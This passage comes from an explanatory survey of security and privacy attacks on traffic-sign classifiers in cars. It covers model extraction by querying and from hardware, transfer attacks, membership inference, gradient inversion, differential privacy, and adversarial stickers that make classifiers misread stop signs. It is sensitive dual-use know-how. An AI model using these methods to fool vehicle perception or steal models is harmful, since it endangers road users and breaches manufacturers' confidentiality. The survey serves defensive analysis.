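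where $x$ is the image written as a list of numbers, $w$ stands for a class's weights and $b$ for its constant. The attacker chose the image and received the percentages, so the only unknowns are the differences between parameters. The equation is linear in those unknowns, so ordinary algebra can find them once there are enough equations.

Suppose a linear classifier sorts colour images of 32 by 32 pixels into the 43 German sign classes. Three colour values per pixel make 3,072 inputs, so each class has 3,073 parameters including the constant, for a total of 132,139. Adding the same amount to every class's score doesn't change the percentages, so the attacker can set one class's parameters to zero and solve for the other 42 relative to it. That leaves 42 × 3,073 = 129,066 unknowns. Each query yields 42 equations, so 3,073 queries are enough if each image adds new information. At Amazon's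 2016 price of $0.0001 per prediction, they would cost about 31 cents. The copy would give the same percentages as the original for any image.

Tramèr and colleagues used a less direct method for models with several classes. They searched numerically for parameters that reproduced the model's answers, and needed about one query per parameter. They copied a digit classifier, which they had trained in their own Amazon account, with 650 queries in 70 seconds. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. They also used 41,216 queries to make a near-copy of a linear face recogniser with 412,160 unknowns, about three times as many as in the sign classifier.

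Deep networks are much harder to copy exactly. The logarithms still give the differences between the final scores, but each score depends on parameters from many layers, multiplied together with non-linear steps in between, so the equations are no longer linear. A numerical search may find parameters that reproduce most of the answers without matching the original. The answers also cannot identify a single parameter file, because reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, does not change the output.

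Tramèr and colleagues copied a small network with 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 parameters. With one query per parameter, the copy agreed with the original on 98.68% of test inputs, and with five, on 99.96%. At the higher rate, copying just one of the German competition winner's networks would take about 7.5 million queries, though the ratio may not hold for deeper networks.

More recent attacks recover exact parameters by looking for inputs at which a single hidden neuron switches on or off. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) points out that these attacks rely on high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and work only on fairly small or simple networks. They do not apply to the larger image networks the paper studies, which run on 16-bit numbers.

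A car's classifier is harder to copy than an online service's because the car shows only its final answer. The attacker has no percentages to take logarithms of, and learns from each answer only which score was highest. Tramèr and colleagues still copied linear models with several classes to better than 99.9% agreement, but needed about 100 queries per parameter. At that rate, copying the linear sign classifier would take 13.2 million queries, or 153 days at one image per second.

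An attacker sitting in the car also has to put a picture in front of the camera, rather than send pixel values directly to the classifier. Exposure, cropping and rescaling all change those values before the classifier receives them. If no symbol appears on the dashboard, the detector may have missed the sign or the tracker may have discarded it, in which case the attacker has learned nothing about the classifier.

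### A rough copy is enough to cause errors

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) pursued the third aim using only class labels in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. In their transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model to imitate the target instead of using a public model. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023) credits them with the first black-box attack on a classifier for the German benchmark.

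The target was a deep network trained on 35,000 of the German images. The simulated attacker knew nothing about its parameters or architecture and started with a small set of other sign images, 1,000 in one version and 500 in another. The attacker used the target to label these images and trained a first substitute on the results. Next, the attacker made a new image from each existing one by shifting its colour values in the direction that most affected the substitute's answer, labelled the new images with the target, and retrained the substitute. This method concentrates the queries where the answer is likely to change. Random noise had not worked in an earlier attempt, probably because it looks nothing like the images the target was built for.

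The image set doubles in each round. By the team's formula, six rounds take 64,000 queries when starting with 1,000 images and 32,000 when starting with 500. The resulting substitutes were far less accurate than the competition's winner. Two reached 71.42% accuracy, and the third, which started with the smaller set, reached 60.12%.

The substitutes were good enough for the attack. Papernot and colleagues altered test images by shifting every colour value slightly in the direction that increased the substitute's penalty. A person can still read the sign, so the altered images count as adversarial examples. At the setting they highlight, these images fooled the substitutes more than 98.98% of the time, and the target misread between 64.24% and 69.03% of them. The least accurate substitute did at least as well as the other two.

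The attack also worked on commercial services, with handwritten digits instead of signs. A network hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the altered digits. Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% after only 800 queries each.

These rates count any wrong answer as a success, so confusing a 50 km/h sign with a 60 counts as much as confusing a stop sign with a speed limit. They also include images that the target would have misread anyway, about 5% for the MetaMind network. The attacker's starting images of signs came from the same benchmark as the target's training images, which may have helped. The attacker altered only image files, so the experiment did not test whether the attack works on a painted sign seen through a windscreen. A later study in the survey, by Woitschek and colleagues, applied model stealing to another classifier for German signs and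 simulated 1,000 transformations of the image, but it did not test real signs either.

Transfer works because two models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes. Each possible image can be treated as a point in a space, with a boundary where the model's answer changes from "stop" to "give way". If a small push in some direction carries an image across the substitute's boundary, the same push will often carry it across the target's. In support of this, Papernot and colleagues found that the substitutes' gradients were correlated with the target's. A gradient is a list of numbers that describes how sensitive a model is to each pixel. An attacker can therefore use a substitute to find which way to push an image, even if the substitute is wrong about many signs.

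Copying the classifier breaches confidentiality, and it can lead to a breach of integrity because the substitute gives the attacker something close to white-box access. Gupta and Passerone record model extraction only as a breach of confidentiality, but *Securing AI Systems* describes it as a stepping stone to evasion. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao et al., 2025) gives the hypothetical example of an attacker who takes a lane-detection model from a vehicle's computer and uses it to create scenes that confuse the car.

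### Taking the model from the car

An attacker who can read the parameters from the car's computer does not need to query the model. Every owner has physical access to that computer, and so does anyone who buys one from a scrapyard. A manufacturer usually installs the same model in many cars, so an attacker may need to extract it from only one.

In 2023 researchers at TU Berlin gained full control of the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. They had the computer in front of them and briefly disturbed its power supply. According to *Back in the Driver's Seat*, the summary of their talk at a congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, the attack let them extract arbitrary code, user data and cryptographic keys, including a hardware-unique key that identifies the computer to Tesla's servers. The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot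 mode* reports that the tools cost a few hundred euros and that the circuit board came from a local scrap dealer.

Neither account describes copying a neural network. In *Glitching AP4*, the team's later slides on the next generation of the computer, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues come closer. Tesla encrypts the parameters before sending them to the car, and the computer decrypts them only inside the secure memory of its neural-network processor. But the slides list the key that encrypts the parameters among the things an attacker can extract, although the chip's most basic keys seem to be safe. Kühnapfel and colleagues conclude that the attack threatens Tesla's intellectual property, "especially weights", and could help outsiders look for adversarial attacks. The slides are strong evidence that the protection can fail, but they don't show that anyone has run a copied Tesla model elsewhere.

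CCC's *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, the summary of a 2025 talk, describes a different problem in older Autopilot computers. The start-up code of an Nvidia chip that Tesla used in Autopilot versions 2 and 2.5 has a flaw, and no software update can repair it because the code can't be changed after the chip is made. The speaker showed that an attacker can exploit the flaw on Tesla's hardware but did not report copying a model from it.

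Attackers can also try to infer the parameters from a chip's power consumption and electromagnetic emissions, which vary slightly with the numbers it processes, without reading its memory. An attacker who knows the input images can guess a parameter's value, calculate how the power consumption or emissions should vary across many images if the guess is right, and compare the prediction with measurements. Cryptographers have long used this method against secret keys. Encrypting the stored parameters doesn't prevent it, because the chip has to decrypt them to compute.

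Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, applied it to an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer that developers build into robots and cameras. They used a probe close to the chip to extract parameters from a two-layer image network with 32 small filters in each layer. They were the first to do so on Tensor Cores, the specialised circuits that modern graphics chips use for neural networks.

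Two layers are far from a full sign classifier, though, and Qaiss and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Kraken*, explain why recovering the rest is hard. They note that the earlier attack assumed the attacker already knew the preceding parameters. They also simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements. Such an attacker needs fewer than ten measurements to recover the secret key of AES, a standard cipher, but may need more than 150,000 to recover the exact parameters of even a simple network.

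Two features of neural networks account for most of the difference. A cipher scrambles its data thoroughly, but a classifier discards detail layer by layer, so the numbers in the deeper layers vary less and give the attacker less to compare. Rounding also makes the attack harder. When the chip adds a small number to a large running total, several different parameter values can produce the same sum, and the attacker can't distinguish them by measuring it.

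An approximate copy needs far fewer measurements, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of layers. In the noise-free simulation, 5,000 measurements were enough for a functional copy of an eight-layer network and 20,000 for an 11-layer one, but 200,000 were not enough for a 21-layer network. With realistic noise, the first layer alone needed more than ten million. At 25 images a second, ten million measurements would take about four and a half days, so a patient attacker could perhaps recover the first layer, but the later ones look infeasible for now. An attacker who wants to copy a modern network from a car would probably do better to target the encryption keys, as the Berlin team did.

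### Defences against copying

The easiest defence is to return less information with each answer. Rounding the percentages helps only a little. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on their attack on softmax models. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one using labels alone. Withholding the percentages altogether, as a dashboard already does, makes copying much harder, but it does not stop a substitute attack, which needs only labels. An online service can also limit the number of queries per customer, but Papernot and colleagues point out that several attackers can divide the queries among themselves.

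Tramèr and colleagues suspected that models that combine several networks' answers, as the German competition's winner did, would be harder to copy closely, but they didn't test this. Such models may still be easy to fool.

Encrypted storage and secure hardware protect the model file. Without them, anyone who removes the storage chip can read the parameters. Tesla's earlier Autopilot computers had unencrypted storage, and the later ones encrypt it. But the car must run the model without help from the manufacturer, so it has to hold the means of decryption, and the Berlin results show what can happen when an attacker has the whole computer on a workbench. Kühnapfel and colleagues recommend keeping keys in dedicated hardware slots whenever possible, so that they never appear in ordinary memory. Preventing attackers from learning about the model by measuring the chip's emissions takes separate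 work. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) covers adding this protection to Edge TPUs, a family of small chips for running neural networks.

The owner can watermark the model by training it to give unusual answers to a few secret images. If a competitor's product gives the same answers, the owner has evidence of copying. Fingerprinting relies instead on distinctive behaviour that the model already has. *Securing AI Systems* describes both as reactive measures that can detect or prove copying but do not prevent it. They may be enough against a rival company, which has to sell its product openly and can be sued, but they are no use against someone who keeps the copy private and uses it to design a sticker that makes the car misread a sign.

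### How much secrecy is worth

An attacker who wants to fool a sign classifier may not need to copy it, which is a serious objection to all these defences where safety is concerned. The German benchmark is public, and so are many models trained on it. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) points out that attackers can train a substitute and transfer adversarial examples from it to the target model "with very little information about the victim". If that is generally true, keeping the parameters secret protects the manufacturer's investment but does little for road safety.

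*Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) has evidence both for and against relying on secrecy. It studied attackers who had only a few labelled samples and never queried the target. With handwritten digits, 66% of their altered images fooled a deep network, rising to 78% when the alterations were twice as strong. With German traffic signs, relatively few altered images fooled a classifier built with Amazon's service, especially when the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer. Attackers who could query the target always did better than those who could not. Secrecy therefore has some value, which seems greatest against an attacker who needs a stop sign to be read as a specific speed limit.

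Papernot and colleagues' paper allows a rough comparison between that value and the value of a sturdier model. They applied adversarial training to a model, then attacked it both with full knowledge of its parameters and through a substitute. The first two columns show the largest change to each pixel value.

| Change used in training | Change used in attack | Success with full knowledge | Success through a substitute |
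|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

In three of the four rows, the attacker without the parameters did better than the attacker who had them, so secrecy helped only in the last row. The training had flattened the model's gradients near ordinary images, which made them a poor guide to where the boundary lay, while the undefended substitute still had useful gradients. Training on larger changes reduced the success of the substitute attack in both comparisons, from 38.54% to 1.31% and from 71.25% to 10.30%. The table understates the value of the parameters, because the attack took a single step per image and an attacker with full knowledge and a slower method would do better than the third column suggests. It still gives a manufacturer good reason to test its classifier on the assumption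 that the attacker already has the parameters.

Secrecy also has a downside for people who are not attackers. According to the summary of the Berlin team's 2023 talk, the hardware that protects Tesla's models from competitors also keeps third parties from camera recordings and other sensor data that could help them investigate crashes. Kühnapfel and colleagues add that outsiders could also check for privacy violations, and warn that "the window for 3rd party analysis is closing".

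## Learning about the images used in training

Camera recordings that could help investigators reconstruct a crash also show passers-by who never consented. A leaked picture of a stop sign harms nobody, but a frame of road footage may also contain faces, number plates and house fronts, along with the place and time of the recording. These can reveal where someone was at a particular time. A large labelled collection of images is also commercially valuable.

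How much of this material reaches the model depends on how the developers prepare it. The German benchmark consists of images cropped closely around the signs, so a sign classifier trained on it can't leak the face of someone standing beside one. But a detector has to learn from whole frames, which include bystanders. The published experiments on sign data mostly use cropped images, so they provide little evidence about leaks of the most sensitive images a manufacturer holds.

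### Was this image in the training set?

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) does this by using differences in how models often behave on their training data and on new data. Training repeatedly raises the model's confidence in the right answer for each training image, so the model might be 99.5% confident about a stop sign from the training set but 98% confident about a similar new one.

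The simplest attack is to call an image a member of the training set whenever the model classifies it correctly. The attacker's advantage is the true-positive rate (the share of members correctly identified) minus the false-positive rate (the share of non-members wrongly called members), so guessing gives zero. For this attack, the true-positive rate equals the model's accuracy on its training images and the false-positive rate equals its accuracy on new ones, so the advantage is the gap between the two accuracies. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (2020) found that more elaborate attacks of the time did not do much better.

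A high confidence is weak evidence by itself, because an easy image gets one whether or not it was in the training set. Stronger attacks therefore use reference models, also called shadow models, which the attacker trains on similar data, some with the image in question and some without it. The best-known attack of this kind, LiRA, first converts the confidence $p$ in the right class to a score that spreads out values close to 100%:

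$$\phi = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In log-odds, a confidence of 98% becomes 3.9, and 99.5% becomes 5.3. Suppose the reference models trained with a certain image give it an average score of 5, the others give it an average of 4, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the target model gives the image 5.5, comparing the heights of the two curves at that point shows that this score is $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely if the image was in the training set as if it was not. The attacker claims membership only when this ratio exceeds a threshold, which is set high to keep false claims rare.

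### Results on German traffic signs

Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues ran this attack on the German benchmark in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026). They trained 256 networks, each on about half of the images, so that every image was in the training data of exactly 128. They attacked each network in turn, using the others as reference models. The table compares the results with those for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. "Improved training" starts from a network already trained on other pictures and adds measures against overfitting, which is learning the training examples too closely.

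| Dataset and training | Accuracy on new images | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| German signs, basic training | 98.69% | 0.27% |
| German signs, improved training | 98.94% | 0.11% |
| CIFAR-10, basic training | 93.63% | 10.27% |
| CIFAR-10, improved training | 97.00% | 0.52% |

Guessing would find 0.1% of members, so the attack barely worked on signs. With about 25,900 members and as many non-members, a rate of 0.27% means roughly 71 correct claims and 26 false ones. Even that flatters the attacker, since real attackers will usually test many more non-members than members. If only one candidate image in ten was in the training set, the share of correct claims is

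$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.274}{0.1 \times 0.274 + 0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 23\%$$

Jebreel and colleagues also gave the attacker in the table an advantage by using the target's own scores to set the threshold. When they set it from the reference models alone and aimed for a much stricter false-positive rate of 0.001%, the attack found 0.031% of members, or about eight images per network.

It is hard to tell which traffic-sign images were used in training because the classifier does almost as well on new images. Its average loss was 0.045 on training images and 0.061 on new ones, a ratio of 1.37, compared with 71 for the basic CIFAR-10 network.

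The benchmark's structure may also have hidden some leakage, because the team seem to have divided the 30 near-identical frames of each physical sign between the training images and the "new" ones. If so, almost every new image closely resembled some training images, which would make it hard to tell which images were used in training. An attacker who wanted to know whether a car had filmed a certain street wouldn't need to identify the exact frames. The experiment didn't test whether such an attacker would succeed, and the result could be less reassuring.

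*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) argues more broadly that these attacks pose a weak threat. None of the 61 combinations of attack and dataset it examined met all its conditions for a realistic attack, such as a competitive target model and reasonable resource demands. In the one combination that used German signs, the target model had 100% accuracy on its training images and 88.1% on new ones. The simple attack would have an advantage of 11.9 percentage points against that model, but the model's accuracy on new images is so far below the competition winner's 99.46% that no manufacturer would want to use it.

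Their argument is convincing for cropped signs, which they class as public, non-sensitive data. An attacker must already have an image to test it, so they learn only that the manufacturer has it too. For a hospital's model, this can reveal a diagnosis, but for a sign classifier it reveals at most that a car passed by. The argument is weaker for detectors trained on whole frames, since a person might have good reason to ask whether a company had used footage of their home.

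### Why model inversion returns a generic sign

Model inversion is an attempt to produce an image, whereas membership inference tests one the attacker already has. The attacker usually starts with a blank or random picture and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the model's confidence in a chosen class. *Securing AI Systems* describes the result as a representative sample of the class and treats the recovery of specific training images as a separate attack, data reconstruction.

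Reconstructing an image by raising the model's confidence in a class usually reveals much less about the training images of a sign classifier than about those of a face recogniser. In a face recogniser each class is one person, so a typical member of the class looks like that person. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) found that pictures recovered from a face recogniser resembled the training photographs more closely as training went on. In a sign classifier a class is a type of sign, such as "stop", and the German benchmark has about 40 physical signs per class on average. These share a shape and a colour scheme but differ in their dents, stickers and backgrounds. Raising the confidence in "stop" therefore favours the common features, and even a perfect attack would produce a generic stop sign like those printed in driving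 manuals.

*Membership Model Inversion Attacks for Deep Networks* (2019) reports that model inversion had worked mostly on simple models and usually returned unrecognisable images from deep networks. Later attacks use image generators to get more natural pictures, but a more natural picture of a stop sign still shows only what stop signs look like.

### What cars reveal when they train a model together

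In federated learning, cars train a model together without sharing their images. A server sends the current parameters to the cars, each car trains on its own footage, and the server averages the parameter changes the cars send back. These changes can reveal more about the images than the finished model does, because each set comes from one car and sometimes from only a few images.

A linear classifier shows how bad the leak can be. Here the gradient lists how the penalty changes with each parameter, not with each pixel. For one image $x$, written as a list of pixel values, the gradients for the weights and the constant of class $k$ are

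$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = (p_k - y_k)\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where $L$ is the penalty and $y_k$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. If the model gives a stop sign 84.4% confidence, the second gradient for "stop" is −0.156, and the first is the whole image multiplied by −0.156. Dividing one by the other recovers every pixel exactly. When a car averages the gradients of many images before sending them, the images blend and this division no longer works.

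Deep networks don't allow such a simple calculation, so the attacker searches for the image instead. The attacker starts with random noise as a guess, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the guess to bring that gradient closer to the one the car sent. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have extended these attacks to large batches of images and to leaks that build up over many rounds of training.

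Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, are more sceptical. They attacked three object detectors, including a small version of YOLO, under conditions that favoured the attacker, with one image per update and its labels known. With normal training, every reconstruction was noise or a faint wash of colour. They also tested whether improving the match would lead the search towards the true image. At points between noise and the true image, they compared a step towards the true image with ten random steps of the same length. The best of the ten improved the match more than the step towards the true image in 88% to 97% of comparisons, depending on the detector.

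One reason is that many networks rescale their internal numbers using statistics of the current image. The attacker doesn't have that image, so the rescaling adds another unknown. When Valadi and colleagues fixed the statistics, faint structure appeared in the images recovered from the small YOLO, but developers don't normally train this detector that way. Their results do not cover a server that tampers with the model, or an attacker who uses a model of what typical images look like. Their experiments also used everyday photographs instead of road footage. A small sign classifier may be easier to attack than a detector.

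The server may be able to learn something private without seeing a picture. Yuca, Internò and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data*, point out that the mix of signs a car sees reflects where it drives, since school crossings and animal warnings are found in particular kinds of places. They simulated 120 cars, each with 300 images from one to four sign classes. The cars used a training method in which each one also reports the squared change in every parameter after local training. A second model inferred a car's most common sign from these reports with 50% to 84% accuracy, compared with about 2% for guessing. The attack worked on both German and Belgian signs.

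This is the clearest evidence of a leak from a sign classifier, but the simulated cars were unusually easy targets. A real car meets dozens of sign types, and accuracy was already lower for cars with more classes. Knowing a car's most common sign also reveals much less than knowing its route. The leak probably isn't limited to this training method, though. In ordinary federated learning, the server has both the parameters it sent out and the changed ones it receives, so it could calculate the squared changes itself.

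To fix this, the team splits every number a car sends into three shares, one for each of three servers. A car could split the value 5 into 12, −9 and 2, so that no single share reveals anything about the value. Each server adds up the shares it receives from all the cars, and combining the three totals gives the overall sum. Accuracy stayed close to that of the unprotected version. For two cars and a model with 1.7 million parameters, the fastest variant took about 20 seconds, but it is secure only if the servers follow the rules. The most secure variant, which tolerates two of the three servers cheating, took an hour and 44 minutes. Neither variant limits what an attacker can infer from the finished model.

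### Differential privacy

Differential privacy sets such a limit by adding randomness to the training. The definition compares two datasets, $D_0$ and $D_1$, that differ in a single record. *Picture the Epsilon* (2026) gives the standard condition for a random procedure $M$, which must hold for every pair of such datasets and every set $S$ of possible results:

$$\Pr[M(D_0) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_1) \in S] + \delta$$

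A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. To apply this to membership inference, let $D_0$ contain the image in question and $D_1$ lack it, and let $S$ be all the trained models that would lead the attacker to claim membership. The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate and the one on the right is the false-positive rate, so

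$$\text{TPR} \leq e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{FPR} + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta = 0$ and a false-positive rate of 1%, the true-positive rate can't exceed 2.718 × 1%, or about 2.7%, so the attacker's advantage is at most 1.7 percentage points. With $\varepsilon = 5$, the same calculation gives 148%, so it sets no limit.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ limits any attack to a true-positive rate of 0.27%, almost exactly what LiRA achieved against the German sign classifier with basic training and no privacy protection. This doesn't make the unprotected classifier equally safe, because the measured rate is an average over all images for one attack, while the guarantee covers every image and every possible attack.

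The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If each image is a record, a cyclist who appears in 30 images gets much weaker protection, because with $\delta = 0$ the effective $\varepsilon$ for those 30 images together can be 30 times as large. A manufacturer that wants to protect people would have to treat all the footage of a person, or at least all the footage from a drive, as one record.

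The usual method, DP-SGD, shrinks any gradient above a set size during training and then adds enough random noise to mask the contribution of any single example (*Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, 2022). The noise also hides some of what the model should learn. In *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025), accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86% without privacy to 71% at $\varepsilon = 5$ and 63% at $\varepsilon = 1.5$, even with the best of the settings tested. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports 56.4% for DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 82.96% for a new method that protects the images but not their labels. That method might suit traffic signs because a single label such as "stop" reveals little, although a car's whole collection of labels can still hint at where it has been.

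There is little evidence on signs themselves. *Can Differential Privacy Practically Protect Collaborative Deep Learning Inference* (2021) added noise for a different purpose, to protect images while a device and a server share the work of classifying them. On the German benchmark, the classifier was practically useless until $\varepsilon$ exceeded 10, a level at which the formal privacy guarantee is very weak.

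Average accuracy may also understate the harm differential privacy does on the road. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) found that accuracy falls most for classes with few examples and for those the model already handled badly. For a sign recogniser, those could be warning signs that drivers seldom see and may need help with. Because attacks on well-trained sign classifiers are weak, the measures against overfitting look like a better choice, as they reduced leakage and raised accuracy slightly. The case for differential privacy is stronger for detectors trained on whole frames, if the loss of accuracy can be reduced.

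### Stealing the footage itself

Someone who copies the manufacturer's archive needs none of these techniques. Gupta and Passerone list data exfiltration, the theft of stored data, separately from membership inference, which gives an attacker who queries a sign classifier only a few uncertain guesses about whether images they already have were used in training. Exfiltration gives the thief the images themselves, including every face and number plate in them, and perhaps the labels that made the collection valuable.

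Adding noise during training does not protect an archive that someone can download, which needs encryption and access control. Roy, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) add in *A Survey of Data Security* that privacy depends not only on secrecy but also on rules about what data an organisation may collect and how it may use that data. To limit what a thief could take, a manufacturer that needs only cropped signs can delete the rest of each frame, and one that needs whole frames can blur faces and number plates before storing them.

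Federated learning also limits how much a thief can steal at once, because the footage stays in the cars instead of a central archive. The Berlin team showed that data can be stolen from a car when they extracted user data from a Tesla computer, but each break-in exposes one car's recordings rather than a whole fleet's. For most manufacturers, this benefit probably outweighs the smaller leak through the gradients, especially if they split the updates among several servers.

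## Changing the sign or the light that falls on it

Someone at the roadside can change what a car does without touching the car, by altering a sign or the light on it until the classifier misclassifies the sign. This breaches the integrity of the classifier's output. Copying the classifier, or working out which images trained it, does not by itself change what the car does.

### How small changes add up

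In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained how very small changes to an image can produce an adversarial example. Researchers often define "small" by setting a limit, $\epsilon$, on how much any single colour value may change. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, such as a speed limit instead of "stop", and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

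A linear classifier shows why small changes can be enough. Take the earlier one for images of 32 by 32 pixels, with its 3,072 inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that its weights for "stop" have an average absolute value of 0.01. The attacker lowers every input with a positive weight and raises every input with a negative one, always by 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale of a digital image. Each change moves the score by only about 0.0003, but they all push it down:

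$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, random changes typically move the score by about 0.017, some 55 times less than the attack does. The attack gets stronger as the number of inputs grows. With the same average weight, it could move the score by 2.17 on images of 48 by 48 pixels, the size the German competition's winner used.

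In the earlier three-class example, "stop" had a score of 4, "give way" 2 and the speed limit 1. In the worst case, the weights for "give way" are the opposite of those for "stop", and the same changes lower the "stop" score to 3.04 and raise the "give way" score to 2.96. "Stop" still wins, but its confidence falls from 84.4% to 48.5%. A shift of 9/255 would change the answer to "give way".

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues treated them as if they were over short distances. Their fast gradient sign method computes an adversarial example in one step:

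$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the penalty from training, $\theta$ the parameters and $y$ the right class. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ has one entry per colour value, and the sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive, negative or zero, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly $\epsilon$. For a linear classifier with two classes, this is the most damaging change possible within the limit. For a deep network, it approximates the most damaging change well enough to cause many errors. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a network misclassified 87.15% of altered CIFAR-10 pictures, with an average confidence of 96.6% in its wrong answers.

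It is less certain whether near-linearity explains these errors. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear explanation "currently generally accepted". *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested its main assumption, that a network behaves linearly between an image and its altered version. It found that the two images lay in different linear regions, and that the network was more non-linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The method works, but Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation for it is incomplete at best.

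In *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification*, Tadessa, Iyangar and Chowdhury (2025) applied the method to the American LISA dataset. They trained a small network on all 47 sign types and attacked it with full knowledge of its parameters. They also used projected gradient descent, which takes several small steps and, after each one, limits each value's total change to $\epsilon$.

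| Largest change, $\epsilon$ | Accuracy after one step | Accuracy after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.93% | 84.93% |
| 0.05 | not tested | 12.40% |
| 0.10 | 17.26% | 5.19% |
| 0.20 | 11.26% | 4.21% |
| 0.30 | 9.48% | 4.21% |

The last two figures for the ten-step attack are identical because ten steps of 0.02 can't move a value by more than 0.20, so the looser limit made no difference. The team seem to have rescaled the images to run from −1 to 1, in which case an $\epsilon$ of 0.10 is about 13 of the 256 levels. The network was also weak already, misreading about one unaltered sign in seven. The results show how badly an undefended classifier can fail when an attacker controls every pixel of its input, but an attacker at the roadside doesn't have that control.

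### What an attack on a real sign has to survive

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the main obstacles to attacking a real sign. The camera's distance and angle change as the car approaches, and the light and weather can change too. The attacker can alter the sign but not the background, whereas digital attacks usually alter both. Printers cannot reproduce every colour accurately, and a camera may not register a change of a few intensity levels. An alteration that works on the road therefore has to be visible, so the team made theirs look like graffiti in the hope that people would ignore it.

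To make one alteration work under many conditions, they optimised it over a whole collection of images instead of one. The collection included photographs of real signs from different distances and angles and in different light, along with artificially cropped, brightened and distorted versions. In slightly simplified notation, they looked for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lambda \lVert M\delta \rVert + P(\delta) + \text{average over } i \text{ of } J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M\delta)),\, y^*\big)$$

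The mask $M$ confines the change to chosen areas of the sign. The first term keeps the change small, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that term. $P$ penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. In the last term, $T_i$ moves and tilts the change to match the sign's position in image $x_i$, and $J$ now penalises outputs other than $y^*$, the wrong class the attacker wants. An alteration that works only from straight ahead gets a high average penalty, so the search favours ones that work from many positions.

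The team tested the results on a stop sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, up to 40 feet (12 metres) away. They then drove towards it at up to 20 mph, filming from the car with a smartphone, and classified every tenth frame. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier gave the wrong answer the team had chosen, which was a speed limit of 45 for the American network and 80 for the German one.

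| Alteration | Classifier | Success when stationary | Success when driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti words | LISA-CNN | 66.67% | not reported |
| Black and white abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The classifier read the unaltered sign correctly in every frame of the comparison drive, so the stickers caused the errors. But some of the attacks only narrowly succeeded. From 5 feet away at an angle of 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave the speed limit 37% confidence and "stop" 31%.

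Eykholt and colleagues built both classifiers themselves and knew all their parameters. LISA-CNN could recognise only 17 types of sign and had an accuracy of 91%. GTSRB-CNN reached 95.7%, but the team had replaced the German stop signs in its data with American ones because they had no German stop sign to put stickers on. They argued that an attacker could closely copy a car's model by model extraction, but extraction is much harder with a car than with an online service.

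Eykholt and colleagues also cropped the sign out of every frame by hand, whereas a car's detector has to locate the sign itself. When they shifted the crop at random, the abstract stickers produced the chosen wrong answer about 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. Counting wrong answers of any kind, the rates were 90% and 100%. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, cites several studies in which altered signs posed no threat to object detectors, which it describes as more common in automated vehicles than plain classifiers. Eykholt and colleagues reported that an improved version of their method could also fool a detector.

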